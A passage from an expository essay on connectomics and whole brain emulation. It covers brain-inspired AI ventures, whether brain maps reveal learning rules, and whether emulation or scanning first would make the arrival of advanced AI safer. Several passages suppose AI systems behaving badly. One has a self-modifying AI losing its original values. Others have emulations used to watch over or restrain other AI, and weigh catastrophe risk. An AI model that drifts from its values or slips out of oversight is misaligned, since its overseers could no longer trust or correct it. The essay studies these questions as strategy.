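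MICrONS is the closest thing to a test of the estimate. IARPA set aside the same $100 million, specifically for machine learning, and got a training method that a blur filter could largely replace. That result is consistent with the estimate of about a day. It is little evidence about a discovery with odds of 1 in 700, because one programme would almost certainly miss it.

### Funders who expect more

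Some well-funded organisations are betting that the estimate is far too low. McCaleb (2026) announced in *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort* that the Astera Institute, a private research foundation, has committed more than $1 billion over ten years to brain-inspired AI designs. Astera alone plans to spend about $100 million a year on the kind of transfer that the essay predicts will be slight. George, who came from Google DeepMind, leads the effort, and the neuroscientist Doris Tsao is its chief scientist.

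Astera's *Neuro-AI* accepts that today's models will keep improving as companies add computing power and data. But it argues that they remain "jagged", meaning very good at some tasks and poor at others that seem no harder, and "dramatically inefficient" compared with a human brain. According to Astera, the brain proves that a better way exists, because it runs on about 20 watts and learns continuously from little data, though nobody yet understands how.

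Adam Marblestone, who leads Convergent Research, the non-profit organisation behind E11 Bio, has a more specific idea of what AI could learn from brains. In *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* (2016), Marblestone, Wayne and Kording proposed that the brain trains its regions on many objectives, which differ between regions and change as an animal develops. Most artificial networks are trained on only one or a few. If the proposal is right, the most valuable part of a connectome for AI would be the pathways that carry these training signals. Copying the cortex alone would leave those pathways out, and testing topology on a digit or addition task would not reveal them.

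Flourish, founded in 2025 by Thomas Reardon and Rob Williams, is the venture most closely tied to connectomics. Bloomberg's *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported its fundraising in April. By June it had raised $500 million at a $2.5 billion valuation, with about a fifth of the money coming from Jeff Bezos, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026). The company plans to equip its own neuroscience laboratory with electron microscopes and study cortical columns, repeated groups of neurons that may be basic units of processing in the cortex. It reportedly expects a breakthrough within five years, and before then it wants to put a model that learns continuously on consumer devices.

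Flourish's main promise is lower energy use. According to SiliconANGLE, a server graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as a human brain to process information, and the company hopes to cut that by more than a factor of ten. This seems to compare the power drawn by one card, about 700 watts for an H100, with the brain's 20 watts. It doesn't account for how much useful work each does. Much of the brain's efficiency may also come from its physical structure, since synapses store and process information in the same place, while a chip uses much of its energy moving data to and from memory. Better wiring in software would not eliminate that energy use, which may be why Flourish is reportedly talking to a chipmaker.

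The case for these bets is that brains learn continually from few examples while using little power. It is a fair case, because no existing AI system matches that combination. But the funders have not yet pointed to a widely used system that a connectome improved. Their funding is also still small compared with the rest of the field's. By the essay's upper figure, the world spends more on AI research and development each day than Flourish's entire $500 million.

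## Can a connectome reveal how a brain learns?

Astera and Flourish are spending heavily to find out how brains learn, and people who fear faster AI progress worry that connectomes will help this work succeed. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks this worry is mostly misplaced. He argued in 2023, and again in an online debate in September 2026, that better maps would reveal little about how the cortex learns but much about the innate drives that make people hungry, lonely or kind. If he is right, connectomics would help researchers more with giving AI good motives than with making it capable.

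His claim about learning holds up well for a single scan of an animal whose history is unknown. Scans have revealed more about learning when researchers knew what the animal had experienced or had also recorded its neurons' activity. His claim about drives is harder to test because nobody has yet mapped the relevant parts of a mammal's brain.

### Learned weights and innate drives

In Byrnes's theory, the cortex, striatum and cerebellum learn from experience, while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain mostly innate circuits that produce drives and rewards. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, which endorses the theory, compares the learning part to an artificial network that starts with random weights, and says the innate part "determines what it is being asked to learn". For example, an innate circuit might make sweet tastes rewarding, and the cortex would learn where the biscuits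 are.

Byrnes thinks the whole cortex runs roughly one learning algorithm. A map of its synapses would therefore resemble the weights of a trained artificial network, which store what the network has learned. The learning algorithm that set those weights is a separate, much shorter program, and nobody can simply read it off them. Byrnes also doubts that a whole-brain map would add much to the MICrONS sample and the vast number of existing papers on the cortex.

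Byrnes expects far more from a map of the hypothalamus and brainstem. He estimates that these regions contain a few thousand small groups of neurons with separate jobs, such as tracking loneliness, and that laboratories carefully characterise about ten a year. At that rate, 3,000 groups would take 300 years. A connectome would show where each group's signals come from and go, which would help researchers choose the most promising groups to study, though it would not by itself identify the group that produces compassion. In his *Book review* of a work on the hypothalamus, Byrnes guesses with low confidence that a program describing the human hypothalamus might run to only a few thousand lines.

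Some of this theory is well supported. Neuron types are most varied in deep regions like the hypothalamus and brainstem, although the cortex and cerebellum contain most of the neurons. *Transcription factor codes patterning neuronal groundplans of the cerebrum* (Elkahlah, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also describes the hypothalamus as a home of "bespoke neural circuits".

The idea of one cortical algorithm is more doubtful. Technology Networks' *Neurons Use Multiple Plasticity Rules for Learning Behavior* describes an imaging study of mice learning a new behaviour, which found that synapses on different parts of a single neuron changed according to different rules. Azizpour Lindi, Chaubey and colleagues (2025) note that the rules measured in laboratory preparations vary widely and suggest that learned behaviours may depend on particular combinations of them.

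The cortex could still use the same mixture of rules everywhere, so these findings don't refute Byrnes. But if the rule depends on where a synapse sits on the cell, a connectome offers a clue to the rule, because it records that position. Most analyses ignore this information, according to *Synaptic clustering emerges from learning and supports covariance discrimination* (2026). The paper suggests using the MICrONS data to test whether inputs that respond to similar things share a branch. It adds that no technology can yet show how the placement of synapses changes while an animal learns.

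The comparison with trained weights also leaves out architecture. Engineers choose an artificial network's layers and connections before training sets the weights, and a connectome also records the brain's equivalent of that architecture. A new architecture can matter greatly to AI, as transformers did. Byrnes replies that smaller studies have already described the circuits that repeat across the cortex. This is a good answer for local circuits but a weaker one for long-range pathways, which small samples cut off. Marblestone's proposal that different brain regions receive different training signals concerns these long-range pathways.

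### One set of weights, two learning rules

A small example shows why a scan can fail to identify a learning rule. Suppose a neuron receives one input for smell A and another for smell B, and learns to predict food. Both weights start at 0. The value of "food" is 1 when food arrives, and after each trial the weight of any smell that was present changes by one of these rules:

Association: change = ½ × (food − this smell's weight)

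Error correction: change = ½ × (food − sum of the weights of all smells present)

If smell A always comes alone before food, the two rules give the same result, because A's weight is the whole sum. It rises to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, and approaches 1. In a second lesson, A and B come together before food. The association rule raises B's weight towards 1 as well. The error-correction rule leaves B's weight at 0, because A already predicts the food and there is no error to correct.

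| | Weights under association | Weights under error correction |
|---|---|---|
| After A alone with food | A = 1, B = 0 | A = 1, B = 0 |
| After A and B together with food | A = 1, B = 1 | A = 1, B = 0 |

A researcher with a perfect scan could tell the rules apart only after the second lesson, and only if they knew which lessons the animal had received. Psychologists give living animals the same two lessons and only need to check whether the animals respond to B.

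Larger simulations suggest that a network's weights do carry traces of the learning rule that produced them. In *Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables*, Nayebi, Srivastava and colleagues (2020) trained 1,056 artificial networks with four learning rules. They then used classifiers to identify the rule from summary statistics, such as the average and spread of the weights. Guessing would have been right a quarter of the time, but the best classifier rarely made a mistake, even on types of network it had not been trained on.

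That classifier had advantages that a connectome cannot provide. It had learned from hundreds of networks whose learning rules were known, and it received measurements from throughout training, while a connectome captures a single moment. The weights it received were also exact, while a connectome gives only rough estimates of synaptic strength. When Nayebi and colleagues added measurement noise, the weights became less reliable than the units' activity. They therefore recommend recording several hundred neurons at widely spaced times during learning.

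Recordings have their own blind spot, which Ramesh, Confavreux and colleagues (2024), in *Indistinguishable network dynamics can emerge from unalike plasticity rules*, demonstrated with one simulated neuron. Its synapses followed Oja's rule, in which x is the sender's activity, y is the receiver's and w is the weight:

change in w is proportional to xy − y²w

The first term is Hebbian, meaning it strengthens a synapse when the neurons on both sides are active together. The second stops the weights from growing without limit. The weights settle on the pattern that accounts for most of the variation in the inputs.

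Ramesh and colleagues trained a program to generate alternatives to Oja's rule, and used a second program to try to distinguish the resulting activity from activity produced by Oja's rule. They found several rules that produced statistically indistinguishable activity even though the weights changed differently. Under the main alternative rule, the weights never settled at the values Oja's rule would have produced. The journal's editors called the evidence incomplete beyond this one case, but Confavreux, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) later found thousands of combinations of rules that could support learning and memory in large spiking networks.

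In Ramesh and colleagues' example, someone who measured the weights could have rejected learning rules that the recordings allowed. This is a problem for the strongest version of Byrnes's claim. A connectome by itself is a poor source of learning rules, but it could help eliminate some of the candidates that recordings leave.

### Scans of animals with a known history

Researchers can study learning with a connectome by teaching an animal something and then scanning its brain. *Synaptic architecture of a memory engram in the mouse hippocampus* (2024) describes neurons that gained connections after taking part in forming a memory. They did so without growing extra axon terminals, because some of their terminals now formed several synapses each. This happened whether or not the receiving neurons had been active at the same time. A purely Hebbian rule requires both neurons to be active, so the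 wiring is evidence against it. The researchers could draw that conclusion only because they knew which neurons had been active during learning.

Another approach compares synapses that must have had nearly the same history of activity. An axon sometimes makes two synapses on the same branch of another neuron, so both have the same sender and receiver. If activity determines how strong synapses become, the two should end up similar in strength, and therefore in size. *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* tested this with 17 such pairs in the rat hippocampus. Their sizes matched so closely that 17 random pairs from the same tissue would match as well only about once in 5,000 attempts. This limits how much chance can affect plasticity there, but it doesn't show what kind of activity strengthens a synapse.

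Wiring patterns might also rule out some candidate plasticity rules. *Self-organization of microcircuits in networks of neurons with plastic synapses* (2014) used theory to show that the form of a plasticity rule can make particular arrangements among small groups of neurons more or less common. A researcher could compare the arrangements in a connectome with those expected under each rule. However, genes and development also shape these arrangements.

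Comparing animals of different ages has this difficulty too. Witvliet and colleagues mapped the brains of eight genetically identical worms between birth and adulthood. Some connections changed consistently with age, probably as part of normal growth. Others differed between individuals, and those differences, like the ones between fly mushroom bodies, could come from experience or chance.

### Dopamine and learning in the fly

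The fly's mushroom body is the best place to see what a wiring map adds to knowledge of learning, because researchers have studied it with nearly every available method. Its Kenyon cells pass smell signals to output neurons that promote approach or avoidance, while dopamine neurons signal reward or punishment. If dopamine arrives while a Kenyon cell is active, that cell's synapses onto the output neuron usually weaken. Experiments on living flies established this before detailed wiring maps were available.

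In *A connectome of a learning and memory center in the adult Drosophila*, Takemura, Aso and colleagues (2017) then mapped one lobe of the mushroom body, including parts of 983 neurons. Only 6% of the synapses from Kenyon cells to output neurons had a dopamine synapse directly on them, so dopamine probably reaches most of the others by spreading through the tissue. The map also contained two unexpected kinds of connection, from Kenyon cells to dopamine neurons and from dopamine neurons directly to output neurons. To find out what the second kind did, the team activated dopamine neurons in flies. This slowly excited the output neurons and could weaken memory recall.

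Wiring had thus revealed new parts of the learning circuit, but it did not settle the rule. Gkanias, McCurdy and colleagues (2022), in *An incentive circuit for memory dynamics in the mushroom body of Drosophila*, describe two rules that modellers had used for the same connections. One was Hebbian, and the other changed weights according to the difference between the expected and actual reward. Both require a smell to be present before its weight can change, which does not fit recordings from flies. Gkanias and colleagues proposed a third:

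change in weight = d × (k + w − 1)

Here d is the effect of dopamine, k is the Kenyon cell's activity and w is the current weight, which rests at 1. Suppose d is −0.5. If the smell is present and k is 1, the weight falls from 1 to 0.5. If the same dopamine signal later arrives without the smell, k is 0 and the weight changes by −0.5 × (0 + 0.5 − 1), or +0.25. The weight rises to 0.75, and the fly partly forgets what it learned. The two older rules would have left the weight at 0.5.

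Gkanias and colleagues took their circuit from anatomy and their learning rule from experiments on dopamine. Their model reproduced the results of 92 experiments on fly learning fairly well, with a correlation of 0.76. Even this rule may be too simple, since *Models of heterogeneous dopamine signaling in an insect learning and memory center* points out that different dopamine neurons respond to different things, not only to reward.

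A September 2026 study of electric fish comes closer to what Byrnes's critics fear. These fish sense their surroundings through electric fields and learn to predict the signals their own bodies cause. *Connectome analysis of a cerebellum-like circuit for sensory prediction* maps the circuit that makes these predictions. The team used the map, along with recordings and modelling, to explain how changes at synapses in several layers work together. Nathaniel Sawtell, one of the senior researchers, told Columbia's Zuckerman Institute (2026) that biological systems "have a lot to teach artificial systems". The institute's announcement mentions continual learning, which AI developers badly want to improve.

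The fish circuit resembles the cerebellum, one of the learning regions in Byrnes's theory, so connectomics can evidently help explain how such a region learns. But scientists already understood this form of learning unusually well, and nobody has yet used the result to improve an AI system. Dorrell and Latham (2026) discuss another possible contribution. Modellers had long assumed that inputs to the main cells of the mushroom body and cerebellum were random, but electron microscopy has revealed hints of order. Recent simulations suggest that this order makes some things easier to learn than others. An engineer could copy this arrangement without knowing the brain's learning rule.

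### Similar neurons connect in mouse cortex

The most direct evidence about the cortex comes from MICrONS, where researchers can compare what neurons respond to with how they connect. In *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025) studied 148 neurons whose axons people had proofread and 4,811 neurons that received synapses from them. They used a model trained on the mouse's recorded activity to predict each neuron's responses to 250 short films, then measured how similar the predicted responses of connected neurons were.

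Neurons with similar responses might connect simply because they are close together. To check this, Ding and colleagues compared each neuron's partners with cells whose branches came within five thousandths of a millimetre of its axon but received no synapse from it. The partners responded more like the neuron than the unconnected cells did. This held within and between visual areas, including for connections from later areas back to earlier ones.

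The model also let the team separate what a neuron responds to from where in the mouse's view it responds. Axons tended to run near cells that were similar to the axon's own neuron in both ways. But among the cells an axon passed, only similarity in what they responded to made a synapse more likely. Any account of how these connections form has to explain that difference.

Ding and colleagues describe the pattern as consistent with Hebbian plasticity, since neurons that respond to the same things are often active together. Neurons with similar responses also had slightly larger synapses between them. But the correlation was only 0.032, so similarity accounted for about 0.1% of the variation in synapse size. A scan also cannot show whether two neurons connected because they responded alike or respond alike partly because they are connected.

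The team's own simulation is the best reason not to infer a Hebbian rule. They used gradient descent, the error-reducing method that AI developers use, to train an artificial network of 1,000 units to classify images. Connections between units with similar responses became more common, to about the same degree as in the mouse. Removing these connections harmed the network more than removing others of the same strength. The pattern is therefore probably useful for vision, but at least two very different kinds of learning can produce it.

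*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* found the same tendency using other measures of similarity, but its wiring data came from the same mouse. So far, the richest connectome of mammalian cortex has revealed a lot about what learning and development produce but little about the learning rule, much as Byrnes predicted.

### What a map of the hypothalamus could show

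Byrnes's hopes for the hypothalamus depend on data that barely exist. IFP, a US think tank that argues for mapping these circuits, says in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment* that nobody has mapped the full reward circuitry of any mammal. The large samples of cortex do not include the deep structures involved. The hypothalamus map that Gersema describes in *Neurobiologists help untangle the brain’s life-support network* covers circuits for sexual and defensive behaviour, but it shows connections between regions rather than between individual neurons.

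Simulations based on fly wiring offer some indirect support, since they reproduced innate reflexes such as feeding without learning. Researchers can also use the male and female fly maps to look for the wiring behind sex-specific behaviour such as courtship.

In mice, researchers have identified neurons for social drives mainly by recording and manipulating them. Byrnes gives Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard as an example of the slow work he wants to speed up. In 2025, her team reported on neurons in the hypothalamus that track the need for company. One group is active when a mouse is isolated and makes it seek company, and another is active when the mouse rejoins others. A connectome could show what feeds into these groups and which other cells are wired in a similar way, but researchers needed the recordings to learn that the groups were related to loneliness.

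Activity in the hypothalamus can also last much longer than the event that caused it. According to Neurobriefs' *Your Brain Is Not Just Hitting "Attack"* (2026), Aditya Nair and colleagues argue that some feeling-like states depend on activity that builds up, lingers and fades. Neurons that excite one another through synapses could sustain this activity, or slower chemical signals could.

In 2024 George Mountoufaris and colleagues disrupted the receptors for two neuropeptides, oxytocin and vasopressin, in hypothalamic neurons that control aggression in mice. The neurons stayed almost as active overall, but their activity no longer persisted as before, and the mice attacked less. Someone with only a wiring diagram might have attributed the persistence to loops of synapses. Byrnes accepts that a connectome is not sufficient and would like the maps to include neuropeptides and their receptors,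 which expansion microscopy may eventually make possible.

### Would decoded drives make AI safer?

Byrnes hopes that if researchers work out how the brain produces compassion, developers could give a similar drive to an AI that learns as the brain does. He argues that this knowledge is unusually safe to pursue because developers don't need it to build a capable AI. A reward function sets the goal of a learning system, while the system's capability comes mainly from how well it learns. Most AI researchers therefore have little reason to study human drives, and the work will not happen unless someone deliberately takes it on.

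His main opponent in the September 2026 debate, who had argued that research aimed at human brain emulation is harmful overall, was less worried about connectomics alone. The critic agreed that studying reward functions was probably safe and worth doing, but expected it to fail because it avoids the question of how intelligence works, which is also what makes it safe. An AI that can change itself may not keep the values it started with, and a list of human drives does not explain what would keep those values stable.

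Byrnes thinks this standard is too high, since people leave the world to their children without proof of what they will do with it and hope that a good disposition will be enough. The critic replied that children share human values because they are human, whereas an AI would be a new kind of mind. The disagreement depends largely on whether kindness comes mostly from the drives themselves or also from the particular way a human brain learns from them, which no experiment has tested. If the way the brain learns also matters, the same drives could produce quite different values in another learning system.

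Other doubts are more practical. One participant thought connectomics more likely to help with safety than with capability, but unlikely to help much with either, because AI that borrows little from the brain is advancing so quickly. Another pointed out that high-resolution methods for imaging the living brain may reach only its outer layers, while the drives lie deeper. Connectomics avoids that problem by slicing dead tissue. But Byrnes suspects that human social drives differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees, so a mouse connectome might miss some of the most valuable circuits. He suggests that a basic human connectome will arrive in 2040, 2050 or later, and researchers would then need years to interpret it.

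The critic also doubted that the cortex holds as few surprises as Byrnes believes. A whole-brain project would map the human cortex along with the hypothalamus, and the human cortex might differ enough from the mouse's to give AI developers new ideas. Byrnes accepts that even his ideal project might speed up AI, but he thinks the risk is small enough to be worth taking.

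## Would it be safer for scanning to come before neural modelling?

How much Byrnes's project could speed up AI depends partly on what researchers already know when they get the maps. Nobody can run a stored scan of a human brain without the rules by which its neurons respond and change, but AI developers could use those rules without a scan. Scanning therefore looks like the safer half of emulation to finish first. This argument is reasonable, but it assumes that emulation would follow soon after researchers find the rules. The order also matters little if developers build advanced AI another way before either half is finished.

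### Emulation as a safety strategy

Differential technology development means speeding up protective or safer technologies relative to dangerous ones. A government might, for example, pay for better vaccines before it pays for research that makes viruses easier to alter. The order can matter even if both technologies eventually arrive, because developing the protective one first means people have it by the time they need it.

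Some AI safety researchers have hoped to use emulation this way. Anna Salamon's *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI* describes an informal poll at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI. The vast majority of workshop participants thought emulation would make the arrival of general AI safer. People already know a good deal about human psychology, so they could choose whom to emulate and design institutions that give the emulations good incentives. Fast copies could also help to monitor later AI systems that are less like humans. But in a related talk, *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Salamon said that emulation would not be a stable resting point.

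If emulation came before advanced AI, people would face two dangerous transitions instead of one, a problem the philosopher Nick Bostrom raised in *Superintelligence* (2014). Suppose advanced AI carries a 20% risk of catastrophe if it comes first. Suppose also that having emulations would cut this to 15%, but that their own arrival carries a risk of 8%. The chance of getting through both transitions is 0.92 × 0.85, or 78%, so the total risk is 22%, slightly higher than if AI had come first. Bostrom also warned that a push for emulation might instead produce AI built from half-understood brain mechanisms.

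A workshop after the 2011 Singularity Summit had already considered the plan. Its report treated emulation before AI as desirable but unrealistic, and argued against speeding up emulation in general. In the online discussion *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, a member of the institute that published the report confirmed that this argument did not rule out speeding up particular topics within emulation. Scanning is an obvious candidate for this.

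Interest revived once advanced AI began to look closer. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) presents faster emulation as a possible case of differential technology development if advanced AI is not too close, a concerted effort could speed up emulation considerably, and that effort would not create other serious risks. On the third condition, the workshop reached no consensus about whether the neuroscience needed for emulation would help AI developers more than it helped safety.

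### Which part arrives last

Sandberg wrote a simple Monte Carlo simulation, which draws many possible futures at random, to estimate when the scans, rules and computers could all be in place and how quickly emulation could then mature. How suddenly it arrives depends largely on which part comes last:

| Last to arrive | What people could do before then | How emulation would probably arrive |
|---|---|---|
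| Computers | Run parts of a mapped brain, or all of it slowly | Gradually, as chips get cheaper |
| Scanning | Build the brain's rules into AI | One brain at a time, after AI developers have had the rules for years |
| Neural modelling | Study stored maps without being able to run them | Perhaps abruptly, because scans and chips are waiting |

Scanning last is the worst order for anyone who hopes to have emulations before brain-like AI, meaning AI that learns as a brain does without copying a particular one. A learning rule is general and might fit on a page, so a developer could put it into an artificial network and train that network the same week. A human wiring diagram describes only one person and takes up about two petabytes if each of 170 trillion synapses needs 100 bits. AI companies would already be using the learning rule while the emulation project was still building thousands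 of microscopes. For this reason, Byrnes wants researchers to work out the cortex's learning algorithm as late as possible.

If neural modelling comes last, the scans will already be done when it succeeds. Byrnes argued in 2023 that brain-like AI would still probably arrive first, but that emulation could arrive at almost the same time. With very good secrecy and some luck, the people with the scans might get a few years in which emulations existed and brain-like AI did not.

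The sudden arrival of emulations would have its own dangers. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the 2026 essay that costed a human scan, estimates that 1% of the world's AI chips could run about 50 emulations at the end of 2027, and all of them about 5,000. If the neural models needed to run a scan arrived after that, a single stored scan could become thousands of copies of one person almost at once, before laws and institutions were ready for them.

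Someone could also steal a scan and wait for the modelling rules needed to run it. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) tentatively favour open research, arguing that it would make emulation safer if the computers running it can be kept secure, but might make it more dangerous if they can't. Scanning first makes the choice about openness harder, because a project would have to protect its scans for years, and publishing the missing rules would make every stolen copy usable.

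### How emulation could lose from a tie

Byrnes gives several reasons why emulation might take years longer than brain-like AI, even if researchers had a complete human connectome. One is that they might understand most of how the brain learns and replace the missing pieces with artificial ones. That would be enough for a working brain-like AI but not for an emulation, which has to match the person.

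The best way to run the brain's algorithms on a chip might also differ greatly from the way neurons run them. An AI developer could use the more efficient version, but the emulation project would have to translate a person's memories into the new format, perhaps losing some of them. The connectome might lack something essential, for example if neurons store memories in patterns of gene expression. Byrnes thinks that theory is wrong, though a much weaker version seems possible to him. Finally, an adult's brain has spent decades learning to control a particular body, so an emulation of it might work badly without a good simulated body.

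These reasons all assume that researchers have to understand the brain before they can emulate it. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap for the field, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) proposed instead that an emulation needs only a database of the brain's low-level details and the local rules that change its state from moment to moment. Researchers might have all of this without learning how it produces intelligence. If Sandberg and Bostrom are right, a project could go from scan to emulation without discovering anything about intelligence that AI developers could use.

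Byrnes thinks this is impractical. He points out that the fastest modern computer can't run the 1972 video game Pong in real time if it has to simulate every transistor in the original machine. To make it fast enough, someone has to know what the circuits do and simulate only that. Sandberg and Bostrom themselves consider it crucial to determine which properties of a brain an emulation has to include.

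The fly simulations give each side some support. Shiu and colleagues reproduced feeding responses using one simple rule for every neuron and no theory of how the brain controls feeding. But in several later models of the whole nervous system, some neurons never stopped firing, and the modellers had to work out which circuits were causing it. Emulating a human brain would probably require much more of this kind of repair.

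The 2008 roadmap also lists AI among the useful applications of "partial results" from emulation research. By 2026 some people saw this potential application as the main reason not to do the research.

### The case against partial success

Byrnes's opponent in the September 2026 debate made the fullest argument of this kind. The opponent agrees that a complete human emulation would be extremely valuable, because an emulated person would start with human values, could become more intelligent by modifying their own program, and might then help prevent a catastrophe caused by other AI. But the opponent objects to what researchers would produce on the way.

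Emulation has many parts, such as the behaviour of single neurons, the wiring of each region and the slow changes behind memory. Some are much easier to study than others, so progress will be uneven. Researchers will be able to make partial emulations long before anyone can emulate a whole person. The critic counts even an accurate long-term model of one neuron as a partial emulation, and is as worried about the tools for making partial emulations as about the emulations themselves.

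Under pressure to get results, researchers will then use machine learning to fill the gaps. This tends to make the system more capable without making it more human, because a component that works is easier to find than the one the brain uses. The critic imagines an emulation that behaves like its original for 30 seconds and then slowly diverges, because training gave it learning rules that are not human. One project proposed at the 2023 workshop would take a similar shortcut. "Lo-Fi Mouse Uploads", estimated to cost $10 million, would record a mouse's life on video and audio and use deep learning to infer a network that behaves like the mouse. It would use a connectome to check the result. According to Foresight Institute, the aim is to upload a mouse "without fully resolving neuroscience".

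AI companies are better placed than neuroscientists to use such a system because they have the chips, the engineers and a strong incentive. Flourish and Astera already want the brain's methods. The critic compares this to AI safety research, where people who wanted to make AI safe had to study how it works and, in the critic's view, sped up its development without finding out how to make it safe.

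Solving anywhere from 5% to 95% of the problem would therefore do harm, and the research would help only if it solved nearly all of it. Suppose a complete emulation would lower the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points, while the partial emulations that come before it raise the risk by one. Every serious project would add the one point of risk, but only a successful one would bring the ten-point reduction, so the research is worthwhile only if its chance of complete success is above 10%. The critic thinks most projects would fall well short.

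The critic also rejects several ways of avoiding the problem. A secret project could in theory go straight to a complete emulation, but it would have to keep a great many people quiet for many years, and others could learn what to try even from a rumour that it had worked. A project could also try to copy the brain without understanding it, but a project that can copy a whole brain could have copied a piece of cortex some time earlier.

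Leaving out the brain's learning rules would keep them from AI developers, but it would produce a frozen emulation, which can't form lasting memories. The critic thinks a person who lasts one minute would be about as useful as a current language model. A participant in the debate suggested running many short-lived copies of one person, each doing part of a task and handing it on. The critic doubted that this would work with copies that last two minutes, or even 30, but found it more plausible with five to ten hours and thought a month would probably be enough. A frozen emulation might behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes, far short of even five hours.

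### Exceptions and replies

The critic's conclusion has exceptions. Connectomics that does not try to work out how the brain learns might do more good than harm, though the critic only half believes this. Emulating only the brain's electrical activity might be easy and useful. If Flourish or another company had already discovered the brain's learning algorithms but had not yet used them to build a dangerous AI, an emulation project could add little to the danger and might be worth racing to complete. AI developers might also find partial emulations harder to use than the critic expects.

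Byrnes agrees with the main point about projects aiming for a complete human emulation, but he makes a firmer exception for connectomics. He and the critic disagree mostly about how much to trust arguments for exceptions. The critic notes that people have often accepted slightly faster AI in return for safer AI, with bad results, and doubts that funders can tell good trade-offs from bad ones. Byrnes thinks funders should be sceptical but still judge each case on its merits.

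Another participant said that a sensible project would begin with flies and mice, and that an emulated mouse would not take over the world. The critic replied that the danger lies in what others could do with the emulation. A company could enlarge the mouse cortex, speed it up and train it on human tasks. Nobody knows whether an enlarged mouse cortex would be good at anything useful. The experiments with fly wiring offer little support for the idea, since most of the networks did only small tasks. But those networks lacked biological learning rules, which worry the critic most.

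The same participant thought that leaks would hardly matter, because AI companies are improving their systems quickly without help from brains. If governments don't stop them, they will build superhuman AI anyway, and if governments do, nobody will be allowed to use what leaks. The critic found this contradictory, because emulation can rescue people from dangerous AI only if an emulated human can do something important that existing AI can't. The project would then have to put that ability into a computer, where AI developers could get at it. The critic also expected a ban to be hard to enforce against small research groups, so new algorithms from emulation research could undermine it.

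The contradiction affects only some reasons for wanting emulations. Someone might want to emulate a person whose values they trust, even if AI is already more intelligent than that person. The project would then give AI developers little they don't already have, but it would also do less good, because the emulation could not outthink the AI it was supposed to restrain.

A third reply is that copying a brain neuron by neuron might reveal little about how it works, just as AI developers can read every number inside a language model and still can't explain most of what it does. Byrnes adds that a rough copy of what a person knows is no threat, because language models already apply existing knowledge very well. He worries only about copying the ability to work out something new. But engineers can use a component without understanding it, by copying it, connecting it to other networks and training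 the result. A copy that nobody understands is therefore safer mainly if it can't learn, and frozen emulations like that have limited use.

### Too late and too slow

By contrast, the 2026 essay on scanning costs predicts that emulation research will do little harm and little good, because advanced AI will probably arrive first. It predicts advanced AI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation is later, in the late 2040s.

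Emulation researchers have made much shorter forecasts. At the 2023 workshop, Robert McIntyre of the company Nectome discussed uploading a human brain within five years and suggested that scanning every synapse would take a year and cost less than $100 million. More than three years later, nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain. The essay's figure of $4 billion for a human scan is also more than 40 times McIntyre's.

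Even with advanced AI to help, the essay expects three steps that are mostly sequential:

| Step after advanced AI arrives | Months |
|---|---|
| Find and check the rules for neurons and synapses | 3 to 12 |
| Scan a mouse, emulate it and compare its behaviour | 2 to 4 |
| Scan a human | 2 to 4 |

The total is 7 to 20 months if no steps overlap. A stored human scan would remove the last row and leave 5 to 16 months. That is a modest gain for years of work, and it would disappear if the scan had left out a molecule that turned out to be necessary for the rules. Going by the essay's figures, scanning first would probably not let emulation catch up with AI that already exists. Byrnes's near-tie assumes that AI developers are also waiting to find out how the brain learns, so it would not apply if they reached advanced AI without that knowledge.

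Emulations would also be slow compared with other software. The simulation updates its neurons every 100 microseconds of the emulated person's time. On the essay's 20,000 chips, each update takes about 11 microseconds. Running at five times human speed allows 20 microseconds per update, which leaves some time for the chips to exchange signals. Ten times human speed allows only 10 microseconds, which is too short even to update the neurons. Copies running at five times human speed would be little help against AI systems that run much faster, although Salamon had hoped that fast copies would keep watch over AI.

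The emulation would also be expensive to run. An hour on those chips costs about $40,000 and yields one to five hours of the person's work, so each hour of work costs $8,000 to $40,000, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. The same chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. Jacob Cannell similarly argued at the 2023 workshop that an emulation must cost no more than an equally useful AI. A smaller network trained to imitate the emulation might be much cheaper, but nobody knows whether it would stay faithful to the person for months or years.

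*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* also questions whether emulations would be safer. Developers can inspect and test an AI system far more thoroughly than a human mind, and an emulated person might not remain trustworthy in such strange circumstances. Making an emulation much more intelligent would alter it more than most drugs alter a brain. These doubts are fair, but they do not show that developers will know how to make AI trustworthy.

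The essay's main exception is a global moratorium on more advanced AI. A pause would give researchers time to finish an emulation, and money spent beforehand could help if it let them finish just before the pause collapsed. The essay estimates that an extra $100 million would bring emulation forward by about 0.3 months. Suppose emulation takes 12 months to build and the pause has a constant chance of collapsing. The chance that the pause collapses within the 0.3 months gained is highest if pauses last 12 months on average:

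0.3 / (2.718 × 12) = 0.009, or 0.9%

Because the timing is unlikely to be so convenient, the essay uses 0.3%. It gives a 1% chance that emulations would be useful and that governments would agree to a moratorium, and assumes that having emulations in time would then lower the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points:

0.003 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.000003

The $100 million would therefore lower the risk by three in a million. Someone who thinks a moratorium is likely could get a much larger figure, because the essay's 1% is the product of two 10% guesses.

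### What would change each conclusion

These arguments can all be valid and still lead to different advice, because they assume different things about timing and risk:

| Conclusion | What it assumes | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| Emulation before other advanced AI is safer | Emulated people stay trustworthy, and their arrival is not itself very dangerous | A few people gain great power by copying or enhancing themselves |
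| Scanning should come before neural modelling | Emulation follows soon after researchers find the rules | AI developers can use half-understood rules years before an emulation works |
| Emulation research is harmful by default | Partial emulations contain something useful that AI lacks, and complete success is unlikely | AI advances so fast without brains that developers ignore them |
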